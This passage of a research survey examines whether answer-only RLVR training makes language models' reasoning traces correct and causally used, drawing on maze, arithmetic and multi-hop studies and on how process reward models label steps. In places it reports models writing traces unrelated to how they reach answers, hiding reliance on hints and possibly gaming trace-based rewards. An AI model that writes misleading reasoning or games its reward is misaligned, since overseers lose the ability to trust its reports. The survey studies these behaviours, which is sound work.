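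Even if the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stays at 30%, a rise in accuracy from 20% to 60% would raise right answers with sound reasoning from 14% to 42% of all attempts. Reasoning on individual problems may also improve while that share stays constant. Ding and colleagues found that flawed traces were most common on problems a model rarely solved and much less common on those it usually solved. As training lets the model solve harder problems, new right answers with flawed reasoning could offset better reasoning on the older ones. However, they compared problems of different difficulty at one point in time, so their result doesn't show that reasoning on any particular problem improved during training.

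Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, tracked groups of problems through training. They took problems that a small Qwen model at first solved less than 10% of the time and separated those it went on to learn from those it never learned despite some right answers. GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning behind right answers from 0 to 5. The scores rose substantially on the problems the model learned but stayed low for many of the others. In one example, the model had to find the volume of a solid. It described the solid as a flat square of area 256, multiplied that by an unexplained 1/8, and got the correct answer, 32.

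Since the groups differ in whether accuracy improved, it is not very surprising that reasoning improved in only one of them. The more informative result is that extra reward didn't close the gap when Chen and colleagues arranged for one in eight training attempts in each group to be correct. They suggest that the model reached these correct answers through shortcuts that don't carry over to other problems, so reinforcing them taught it little.

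Two studies of grade-school word problems show that the result depends heavily on how the correctness of the steps is measured. Both trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the GSM8K dataset with GRPO and nearly the same settings. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label errors in the traces and found fewer after training. On problems that only the trained model solved, the share with an error-free trace rose from 0% to about 85%, but the original model's score was zero by definition because the study counted only traces with correct answers. The share also rose, to as much as 96%, on problems that both versions solved, which is a fairer comparison.

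GPT-4o's error labels were poor. They agreed with human labels 57.8% of the time on a set of 200 responses, 100 with no error and 25 with each of four kinds of error. Always answering "no error" would have scored 50%. Samineni and colleagues therefore claim only that the traces became more locally coherent, not that they became valid derivations.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, report the opposite trend. The share of valid traces fell from 56% in the original model to 40% after answer-only training. The sample had only 45 questions, so the difference is seven traces and could easily be due to chance. Neither study settles whether answer-only reward improves the steps of small models. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports a more favorable result on harder problems, where two measures of trace quality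 rose along with accuracy.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted mistakes in reasoning and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect them from a model's internal activity at 13 points during training on GSM8K. Given one flawed and one sound example chosen at random, the probes ranked them correctly about 80% to 84% of the time, and this barely changed over the run. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training makes a model use its best existing reasoning more often without changing that reasoning. This fits Yue and colleagues' view. The probe results are also compatible with written steps becoming more correct, because a model can make fewer mistakes even if its internal activity doesn't distinguish them any better.

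### Mazes with a program as the judge

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided unreliable judges by choosing a task with exact rules. A model receives a 30-by-30 grid with walls, a start and a goal, and must write a path. The path is right if every move is legal and it ends at the goal, even if a shorter path exists.

Before giving the path, the model writes out an A* search, a standard method for finding routes. A* keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. For each cell, it records the number of moves from the start, g, and an estimate of the moves remaining, h, which is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. At each step, it moves the open cell with the lowest g + h to a closed list and adds that cell's free neighbors to the open list. Once the goal is on the closed list, A* can reconstruct the path. The trace has one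 line for each operation. For example, `create 4 7 c3 c9` adds the cell at (4, 7), which is three moves from the start and an estimated nine from the goal.

A program replays these lines and rejects the whole trace at the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace if the search leads to a different path from the one the model gives.

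Valmeekam and colleagues trained two models, each with about 380 million parameters, from scratch to imitate correct A* traces. One learned from 500,000 single-route mazes, which have exactly one way between any two cells. The other learned from 500,000 scattered-wall mazes, where walls fill 30% to 50% of the grid at random and routes can form loops. The researchers then trained each model with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes of its type, with 16 attempts at each, rewarding only the path. The table shows the results after 140 GRPO steps. Multiplying the first two measures gives the last one, which corresponds to CoT-Pass@1.

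| Model | Test mazes | Right path | Right paths with a valid trace | Right path and valid trace, share of all mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-route | Single-route | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% | 78% → 88% |
| Single-route | Long corridors | 54.0% → 62.4% | 87.4% → 92.9% | 47% → 58% |
| Scattered-wall | Scattered-wall | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% | 46% → 39% |
| Scattered-wall | Caves with loops | 62.1% → 91.2% | 85.2% → 45.7% | 53% → 42% |
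| Scattered-wall | Single-route | 40.8% → 63.7% | 89.0% → 52.1% | 36% → 33% |

The single-route model improved on every measure in the table, although the paper's summary reports better answers without any improvement in validity. The scattered-wall model solved many more mazes after training, but its traces were valid less often. New right answers with invalid traces can't fully explain this decline, because the model also solved fewer mazes by a valid search than before (last column).

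The decline came in the second half of training. The scattered-wall model solved 46% of scattered-wall mazes with a valid trace at the start and 54% at step 70, the halfway point. This share then fell to 39%, while accuracy rose from 82% to 89%. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model that reasons about images. Under an answer-only reward, the model's score for reliable reasoning peaked at 51% after 20 to 30 training steps and then fell to 47% by step 140. The share of traces that contradicted the model's own answer rose from 6% to 19% between steps 60 and 140. Studies that measure only the start and end of training would miss such a peak.

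An invalid trace in these experiments may be almost entirely correct. If a trace has 400 operations and slips occur independently, validity would fall from 81% to 43% if the slip rate rose from one in about 1,900 operations to one in about 480. Valmeekam and colleagues don't report the share of correct operations, so it may have fallen only slightly. They also didn't repeat the GRPO run with a second starting model. When they repeated the earlier imitation training with a different random seed, they listed much lower validity, from 19% to 62%. Those figures are so close to the model's accuracy that they may be shares of all mazes instead of right answers. If they are shares of right answers, chance differences between runs are as large as the apparent effect of GRPO.

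### When the training traces are wrong

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on swapped traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with the A* search from a different maze. On single-route mazes, the model trained on swapped traces found a correct path 83.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces and 10.0% for one trained on paths alone. On scattered-wall mazes, the rates were 89.1% with swapped traces and 56.2% with correct ones. GRPO then raised the swapped-trace models' accuracy to 99.5% on single-route mazes and 98.5% on scattered-wall mazes, but none of their traces were valid before or after GRPO.

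Irrelevant traces evidently helped these maze models, but in the iGSM experiments, a model with swapped traces did worse on harder problems than one with no traces. The reason for this difference is unclear, though the maze models may have used the extra text as room for computation unrelated to its apparent meaning. Regardless, a path reward gives such a model no incentive to start writing relevant searches.

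Mixtures of correct and swapped traces are more revealing. Here Valmeekam and colleagues used 50,000 single-route mazes and then the same kind of answer-only GRPO:

| Swapped share of training traces | Right path | Right paths with a valid trace | Right path and valid trace, share of all mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% | 55% → 76% |
| One half | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% | 50% → 65% |
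| Three quarters | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% | 18% → 12% |

All three models became much more accurate. The two that began with mostly valid traces ended up solving more mazes by a valid search, and the one that began with mostly invalid traces ended up solving fewer that way. Among correct paths alone, however, the share with valid traces rose only for the one-quarter model and fell for the other two. The contrast between the one-quarter and three-quarters models resembles Barzilai and colleagues' theoretical example, in which the same reward leads to a correct or an incorrect procedure depending on the starting model. The contrast comes from single runs, but it is some of the most direct evidence that an outcome reward can amplify whichever procedure already succeeds.

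### The case against reading traces as thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), from the same research group at Arizona State University, argue in *Position* that results like these are a reason to stop treating the text before an answer as a record of reasoning. They say readers take DeepSeek-R1's "aha" as a sign of sudden insight, when it may only imitate how people write when they solve problems. Swapped traces show that such text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. They cite similar results for question answering, where models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers did better than those trained on correct traces.

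Kambhampati and colleagues also warn that showing people a trace can lead them to accept wrong answers. In an experiment, people who couldn't check the answers themselves were more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when they saw a trace or a summary of it. The researchers therefore recommend checking solutions with independent tools and letting models use whatever intermediate text works best, even if no one can read it. The exception is tool calls, which have to be in a form the tool can process.

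Some researchers have found that certain patterns in reasoning traces, such as changes of perspective, are associated with better answers. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that this work is often qualitative and doesn't connect a trace's content to the result. Others, including Korbak and colleagues (2025), accept that the connection is fragile but want developers to protect it so that people can monitor models. Kambhampati and colleagues take this request as a sign that the connection can't be relied on.

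Their argument is strongest as a warning against assuming that a readable trace is a true account. They accept that traces can have a meaning people understand, but say they need not. They also write that there is little reason to expect answer-only training to improve validity. Wen and colleagues proved a theorem that gives a reason to expect it, and soundness rose in their training run, as validity did for the single-route maze model. Checking only the solution also doesn't help when nobody can check it, as with the long-range forecasts Ought had in mind when it argued for supervising steps.

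### Why the results may differ

Pretraining may explain part of the difference between the mathematics and maze results. Qwen2.5-32B was pretrained on a vast amount of text in which correct reasoning tends to precede correct conclusions, whereas the maze models had been trained only on A* traces. Valmeekam and colleagues trained one pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate searches written in English. When trained on correct traces, it solved 99% of the long-corridor mazes, all with valid traces, compared with 77% when trained on swapped traces and 78% when trained without traces. So correct traces did help a pretrained model generalize, at least to that kind of maze. Valmeekam and colleagues didn't then apply GRPO to this model, which would have separated the effect of pretraining from that of the task. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the single-route model also started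 without pretraining and its traces improved.

The standards of correctness differ as well. A judge of mathematics will often accept a solution that leaves out an obvious step or corrects its own error, but the A* program rejects any trace with an omission. If a model learned to skip the line that opens a cell before closing it, a person might consider that a harmless abbreviation, but the program would count it as an error. Something like this may have happened to the scattered-wall model. Across five kinds of test maze, the share of traces whose first error was closing a cell not on the open list rose from 18% to 40% during GRPO, while the share that the program couldn't parse fell from 31% to 22%. A judge as lenient as those in the mathematics studies might have found much less deterioration in the maze traces, and a program as strict as this one might have found less improvement in mathematics.

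The most important difference is probably how much a faulty trace lowers the chance of a right answer. Combining the published figures for the scattered-wall model gives a rough estimate. Before GRPO, about 97% of its valid traces led to a right path, compared with about 10% of its invalid ones. This gap should have favored valid traces, and they did become slightly more common at first. By the end, 53% of invalid traces led to a right path. The model had learned to solve mazes without relying on an exact search, and the reward no longer penalized most of its invalid traces.

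The 97% success rate for valid traces can also mislead, because it leaves out every attempt at an exact search in which the model made a mistake. If a looser search reaches the goal more often than an attempt at an exact one, GRPO will favor the looser search, even though valid traces almost always succeed.

In competition mathematics, a wrong step more often leads to a wrong answer, unless the model remembers the answer or has a good shortcut, so answer-only reward does more to discourage wrong steps. PhantomWiki's questions about fictional families are probably closer to mathematics in this respect. If a question asks for the nephew of someone's friend, a model that picks the wrong friend will usually name the wrong nephew. But a model that names the right nephew gets full reward even if it never identifies the friend, or identifies her but leaves her out of the trace.

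## Does the model use the correct steps it writes?

A model's answer can be fixed before it writes the first step. In that case, the steps have no effect on the answer, even if they are all correct.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, sometimes kept writing reasoning steps after their final answer could already be predicted. They cut traces short at many points and made the model answer immediately. They also trained a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity, and used a second language model to check whether the text so far indicated an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that mainly requires recall, the forced answers and the probe predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start, well before the second model could do so from the text. On one history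 question, the probe's confidence was over 90% from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 went on to discuss all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance, and for DeepSeek-R1 they improved at nearly the same rate. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 settled on their MMLU-Redux answers later in the trace, probably because they could recall fewer of them.

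Probe results need some caution because a probe may detect a word the model is about to write instead of a decision it has made (*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, 2026). In that paper's experiments, a probe's accuracy was at chance sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer and 86% one token before. The forced answers in *Reasoning Theater* don't depend on a probe, however, and they showed the same contrast between easy and hard questions.

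### Measuring whether the trace matters

Boppana and colleagues studied models that had finished training. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) instead tracked how much models' answers depended on their reasoning traces during training that rewarded only the final answer.

Their first measure is causal importance of reasoning (CIR). Take a question, a trace of T tokens and the answer the model gave after it. Cut the trace after its first k tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability pₖ that it gives the same answer. Then compare pₖ with p_T, the probability after the whole trace, and average over every cutting point:

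CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the model's answer or anything else, so

JS(a, b) = H((a + b)/2) − (H(a) + H(b))/2

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). With base-2 logarithms, JS runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for 0% against 100%.

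In a small invented example, the trace leads from David through Maria and Tom to Leo, and each name counts as one token. The table compares a model that works out the answer as it writes with one that has the answer before it starts writing. It shows the chance that each model answers "Leo" when the trace is cut off at each point.

| Last name before the cut | Working it out: chance of "Leo" | JS | Starting with the answer: chance of "Leo" | JS |
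|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 10% | 0.53 | 85% | 0.004 |
| Maria | 10% | 0.53 | 90% | 0 |
| Tom | 50% | 0.15 | 90% | 0 |
| Leo | 90% | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Average (CIR) | | 0.30 | | 0.001 |

The two models write the same correct trace, so every measure of groundedness would score them equally.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace is clear enough for someone else to follow. A program first deletes every occurrence of the answer from the trace. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, then tries to follow the remaining steps to an answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. For the equation 91a + 101 = 2103, a trace that reaches a = 2002/91 passes because GPT-4o-mini can finish the division without seeing the question. A trace that only says "isolate a, then divide" fails because it leaves out the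 numbers.

### Forty tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks, using 20,000 examples for each. They left out tasks that the model already did well or always failed, and preferred tasks with more than two possible answers.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17, so answer-only training did not generally stop the model from using its traces. It didn't reliably make the model use them either, since CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that began with high scores tended to end with high scores (the rank correlation was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR), much as the maze models tended to keep the kind of trace they started with.

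The traces changed differently depending on the task. On a geometry task, they came to include slopes, line equations and the calculation of an intersection. On a task that asks for a series of changes to a grid of numbers, accuracy rose while the traces shrank to a plan with no intermediate grids. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters ended training with "reasoning process here" as its whole trace on futoshiki, a number puzzle. That phrase was the placeholder text from its instructions.

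Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks with smaller gains, SR fell in 63% of cases. Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could do many of these tasks without writing out its reasoning, so they repeated the training with a prompt that made it answer directly. The model that answered directly finished about 5 points ahead on average on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, but 18 points behind on tasks where at least one had ended higher. This comparison is the most convincing part of the study because it doesn't depend on either measure being good. It shows that low scores mostly occur on tasks where writing out the steps doesn't help.

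Results were better on harder problems. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

The results for other models were similar. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with low scores on most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with higher SR on more tasks, although its CIR stayed near zero on some. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding from other work that standard RLVR lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. By contrast, a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), cites a finding that outcome-based training raised faithfulness at first and then stopped helping.

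### What the two measures miss

Neither measure checks whether the steps are correct. In the trace that Yu and colleagues print from the end of the MATH training, the problem asks for the area of the region between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|, which is a square with diagonals of length 3 and an area of 4.5. The model wrongly describes the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. A verifier could still do that multiplication if the answer were deleted, so the trace would probably count as sufficient, and the model may well have used it.

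Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because a trace can pass without containing every necessary step. A low score is therefore reasonable evidence that a trace is vague when the task is a calculation, but not when it is a look-up. If the program deletes "Leo" from "The son of Tom is Leo", a verifier without the articles cannot recover the name, so a flawless trace fails. One of the 40 tasks asks how two relatives are related, and a printed trace for it reads "Lucas is the father of James. Therefore, Lucas is James' father." Deleting "father" removes the only word that states the relationship. To apply SR to multi-hop questions, researchers would have to show the verifier the articles both times and withhold only the question.

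The choice of verifier seems to matter little. GPT-4.1-mini gave almost the same scores as GPT-4o-mini (correlation 0.97), although two small models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

CIR depends on where in the trace the model finds the answer. Suppose a model needs the first tenth of its trace to find the answer, which raises the answer's probability from 10% to 90%, and spends the rest checking it. Its CIR is only about 0.05, so the trace looks unused even though the model needed part of it. The comparison with direct answering makes this effect an unlikely explanation for most of the low scores, but it could matter for models that write long checks.

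A high CIR is also ambiguous, because CIR leaves the answer in the trace and the model may copy it from the last line. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that a model given a completed chain of reasoning tends to copy the stated answer instead of retracing the steps. It also found that the steps mattered while the model was writing them. The model was right 1.5% of the time when given only the question, and it already had the answer after one step in fewer than 5% of the cases it eventually got right.

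Another test replaces the trace with one written for a different question. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) did this with traces of similar length, and the probability of the original answer fell on average for every model tested. So the content of the trace affected those models, not just the presence of some text. But an irrelevant trace could also distract a model that would have done fine without one, so the test doesn't show that the model needed the original. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates whether the model needs the trace, which can be tested by cutting it short, from whether the trace constrains what the model writes next, which can be tested by inserting an error.

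The models in Yu and colleagues' study are also small by current standards. A larger model could probably do more of these tasks without writing out steps, which would lower CIR on the same tasks. Harder tasks might raise it again.

### Two ways to make the trace matter

Yu and colleagues first tried a little SFT before the reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write clear solutions. The small model learned to imitate the reasoning in these solutions but not the final answers. It then went through the usual answer-only training, with these approximate results:

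| Solutions used for SFT | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose from about 30% without SFT to 50–63% with the larger sets. Kabra and colleagues found that SFT on worked solutions helped little on real questions, but they didn't follow it with reinforcement learning. Here, SFT improved the traces, and training with the answer reward then started from those better traces.

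The other remedy needs no expert solutions. It adds one of the two measures to the reward:

reward = answer score + α × SR, or reward = answer score + β × CIR

To save computing time, the CIR version cuts the trace at only ten points. A weight of 1 worked best for both rewards. In the training curves, each added reward generally raised both measures, while accuracy stayed close to that of answer-only training. Three further runs with the CIR reward, at a weight of 0.8, also ended with about the same accuracy. Yu and colleagues didn't have the resources to repeat the runs with the SR reward.

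A model might earn the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, so the traces were also scored after paraphrases of the question were removed. SR still rose. In a separate check by a language model, the traces had more concrete steps and explicit calculations but less varied wording.

Neither reward depends on whether a step is correct, so these are not process rewards. With α = 1 and an answer score of 0 or 1, a clear trace with a wrong answer gets the same reward as a vague trace with a right one. In one printed example from the SR training, the trace is specific and easy to follow, but the reasoning makes no sense. The task is to find the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model's answer gives ten swaps for each of two patterns, then a minimum of −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps".

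*Why2Speak* (2026) had less success with a reward for dependence on the trace, which did not increase that dependence. One suggested explanation is that a model can learn to depend on having some text in the reasoning slot, whatever its content. In that study, repeat runs with the same reward also differed more than runs with different rewards, so small changes on single tasks in Yu and colleagues' results may be due to chance. *CRoS* (2026) reports that a causality reward based on scrambled traces improved accuracy and faithfulness. Any reward on the visible reasoning can also teach a model to write what scores well, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

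### Do multi-hop questions need written steps?

Kabra and colleagues didn't cut traces short or compare their models with ones trained to answer directly, so it is unclear whether the models used the correct intermediate answers they wrote.

Models can sometimes chain two facts without writing out the steps. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. When the models had learned the two facts from separate documents, they did no better than chance unless they could write out the steps. But when the prompt contained both facts, along with those for ten other couples in random order, Llama 3 8B sometimes answered correctly without writing any steps. Kabra and colleagues' prompts also contain all the evidence, so a model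 might be able to find the bridge entity internally, then either name it afterwards or never mention it.

Answering without written steps gets harder as the chain grows. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions about well-known facts this way, but only 34% of three-hop questions. Nwadike and colleagues explain that this happens because a language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of sequential work before it produces a token. Writing an intermediate result lets the model start the next step from that result.

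PhantomWiki's questions have up to nine hops, and models as small as Kabra and colleagues' probably need to write out the steps to answer the longer ones. Many of the real test questions have only two hops, and it is harder to tell whether the models need written steps for those.

The rise in containment is some evidence that writing the names was useful during training, because in Barzilai and colleagues' analysis an outcome reward reinforces only choices that raise the chance of a right answer. This could also explain why traces shrank to vague plans on some of Yu and colleagues' tasks, where writing the steps brought no benefit and so was not reinforced. But a model that learns to write the names because they help with nine-hop questions about invented families may keep writing them on two-hop questions about real people, where it could answer without them. In that case, the names that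 Kabra and colleagues counted on the two-hop questions would be correct, but the model would not be using them to answer.

Editing a step, as Nwadike and colleagues propose, would help show whether the model uses the steps it writes. In the opera example, a researcher could change "Ida Holm composed *The Salt Road*" to "Clara Weiss composed *The Salt Road*" and let the model continue. If it answers "Austria", where Weiss grew up, it used the name. If it still answers "Norway" without comment, it probably didn't use it. If it corrects the error, the test is inconclusive, because the model evidently read the sentence.

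### What a reader can infer from correct steps

If someone checks a trace against the articles and finds that every step is correct, they can trust the answer, even if the model did not use those steps to reach it. For example, if Ida Holm composed the opera and grew up in Norway, then the answer is Norway.

Correct steps are much weaker evidence about the model, because they don't show that it would reason the same way on the next question or that nothing else influenced the answer. A model that found "Norway" in a leaked answer key could write the same two sentences about Holm. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites a study in which reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. An auditor therefore can't use a sound derivation to rule out reward hacking.

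The evidence that a model uses the steps it writes is stronger when it can't do the task without writing them. An auditor can test this by asking the same question several times and requiring an immediate answer. If the model nearly always fails under this condition but nearly always succeeds when it writes out its steps, then writing them helped. Showing that the model relied on a particular step requires editing that step and checking whether the answer changes.

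## How does a process reward model score each step?

A process reward requires a score for every step of every trace that a model writes during training. If the task has exact rules, a program can supply these scores. For example, a synthetic generator can compare each step with its stored facts, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof. For reasoning in ordinary language, developers usually train a second model, the process reward model (PRM), to judge the steps. The meaning of its scores depends heavily on where its training labels came from.

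### From a trace to a reward

Take attempt B at the birdwatching question, which reached the right answer, Leo, by calling Anna the sibling of Maria instead of her sister-in-law. Building a PRM starts with splitting traces like this one into steps. One sentence per step gives four:

1. The person whose hobby is birdwatching is David.
2. The friend of David is Maria.
3. The sibling of Maria is Anna.
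4. The son of Anna is Leo.

Longer traces are harder to split. Developers often split mathematical solutions at blank lines, but some models use so many blank lines that a step ends mid-thought, and others use so few that one step contains several thoughts. For *ProcessBench*, a test of how well models find errors, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model move the breaks so that each step was logically complete, and discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the process. Liu and colleagues describe other methods, such as merging neighboring steps or splitting according to the model's confidence.

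Next, each step is labeled correct (1) or wrong (0). Steps 1 and 2 get a 1, and step 3 gets a 0. Developers often discard everything after the first wrong step, so step 4 gets no label.

The PRM is usually a language model that developers retrain to output a number r between 0 and 1 at the end of each step. If y is the step's label, training minimizes

loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

summed over the steps. A PRM that gives 0.9 to a correct step has a loss of 0.11 on that step, but one that gives 0.9 to a wrong step has a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive.

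Finally, the step scores have to become a reward. Suppose that a PRM gives the four steps of attempt B 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.80. It gives attempt A, which correctly names Tom as the sibling, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95. There are several ways to combine them:

| Rule | Attempt A (sound) | Attempt B (wrong sibling) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Sum | 3.70 | 2.85 |
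| Last score only | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Change from the previous step (steps 2, 3 and 4) | −0.05, 0, +0.05 | −0.05, −0.70, +0.60 |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the probability that every step is correct. Using the minimum score means rating a trace by its worst step. The product and the minimum both differ clearly between the two attempts, while the last score barely differs.

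The change rule gives each step its own reward. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses such changes to find errors, comparing the score at the end of each step with the score at the end of the previous one. In attempt B, the rule heavily penalizes the false statement about Anna, but it also gives the next step +0.60 because it looks better than the very bad step before it.

The best rule for combining step scores depends on the kind of scores the PRM outputs. According to *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), researchers usually take the product for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong, and the minimum for several PRMs that output other real numbers. Multiplying would be a mistake if scores can be negative, because two bad steps with negative scores would give a positive product.

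### Labels from people

The best-known human labels come from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Lightman and colleagues had people label steps in solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, written by a model based on GPT-4. A step was positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and easy to check but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

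The markers could see the right answer but not a worked solution, since a worked solution might have biased them toward one method. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. For most of the project, they stopped marking a solution at its first negative step.

The researchers mainly asked people to label solutions with a wrong answer but a high score from the current PRM, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a simulation with smaller models, this kind of selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. But it also meant that only 14% of the labeled solutions ended in a right answer, so PRM800K can contain relatively few traces like attempt B, where a false step leads to the right answer.

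The project's headline result was that the PRM picked a solution with the right final answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The solver (the model that writes the traces) produced 1,860 solutions to each problem, the PRM picked the one with the highest score, and a program checked its final answer. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't train the solver with the PRM's scores, so the result shows that step labels help a PRM pick solutions with right answers, but not that a process reward makes a solver's own steps more correct.

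The choice of scoring rule hardly mattered for this purpose. When neutral steps counted as good, the product gave 78.2% and the minimum gave 77.6%. When they counted as bad, the product gave 77.4% and the minimum gave 77.8%.

Even this PRM missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution included only five ways to swap balls of the same color, but there are ten, because Bob has two balls of that color to choose from. The PRM accepted this step and the resulting final answer of 1/6, when the correct answer is 1/3.

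### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, computed labels instead. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate it, they gave a trace up to that step to another model, the completer, which finished the solution N times. The soft label is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

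Here are invented results for eight continuations of steps from the birdwatching question. The last row comes from attempt D, which picked the wrong birdwatcher.

| Step | True? | Continuations ending in "Leo" | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The birdwatcher is David | Yes | 5 of 8 | 0.63 | 1 |
| The friend of David is Maria | Yes | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The sibling of Maria is Anna | No | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 1 |
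| The birdwatcher is Paul | No | 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 1 |

The false statement about Anna gets the highest soft label, because Anna's son is Leo and only one look-up remains. The statement about Paul gets a hard label of 1 because a single continuation corrected the mistake by starting again.

Wang and colleagues labeled about 440,000 solutions this way, with eight continuations per step. That takes a lot of computing, since a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations. Liu and colleagues mention a later method, OmegaPRM, that uses binary search to find the first error. For a 16-step solution, that means testing four or five steps instead of all 16.

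To check the labels, Wang and colleagues marked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time, but their accuracy declined with more continuations. This can happen because more continuations give a false step more chances to reach the right answer. If each continuation from a false step has a 10% chance of reaching it, at least one succeeds 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% of the time with eight. Using fewer continuations makes it more likely that a true step is labeled false. If each continuation from a true step in a hard problem has the same 10% chance, all of them fail 66% of the time with four continuations and 43% of the time with eight.

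Soft labels avoid the all-or-nothing rule but are imprecise. For a step with a 50% chance of success, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of 18 percentage points.

### Is the step true, or likely to succeed?

A label from continuations measures the chance of eventual success, whereas a careful human marker judges whether the step itself is correct. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish a PRM, which should judge the current step, from a value model, which predicts the eventual outcome. By their definition, training on continuations produces something closer to a value model, even if its developers call it a PRM.

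The difference matters whenever a solver can recover from a mistake. If a trace gives 7 × 8 as 54 and corrects it to 56 two lines later, the false line can get a high label because most continuations make the same correction. In attempt B, the false step leads to the right name without any correction. A true step can also get a low label if the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer. Because the label depends on the completer as well as the step, the same step can be labeled wrong with one completer and correct with a better one.

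Right answers are also poor evidence of correct steps on hard problems. Experts who marked the solutions for ProcessBench found a wrong step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K, 18.8% of those for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench, and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad-level problems. A continuation that reaches the right answer on Omni-MATH is therefore quite likely to contain an error of its own.

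*Math-Shepherd* contains a possible example of a high score for a false step. On a Hungarian exam problem about a sequence that starts at 18 and changes by d each time, its PRM ranked a solution with the right answer, −18, above one that ended in −8. An outcome reward model ranked the wrong one higher. But as printed, the solution ending in −18 gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d instead of 108 + 15d, and the PRM scored that step 0.85.

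A PRM trained on continuations thus rewards much the same thing as an outcome reward, only earlier in the trace. This can speed up learning, but it does little to discourage false steps that reliably lead to the right answer. The step scores that Jia and colleagues derive from the final reward have the same limitation.

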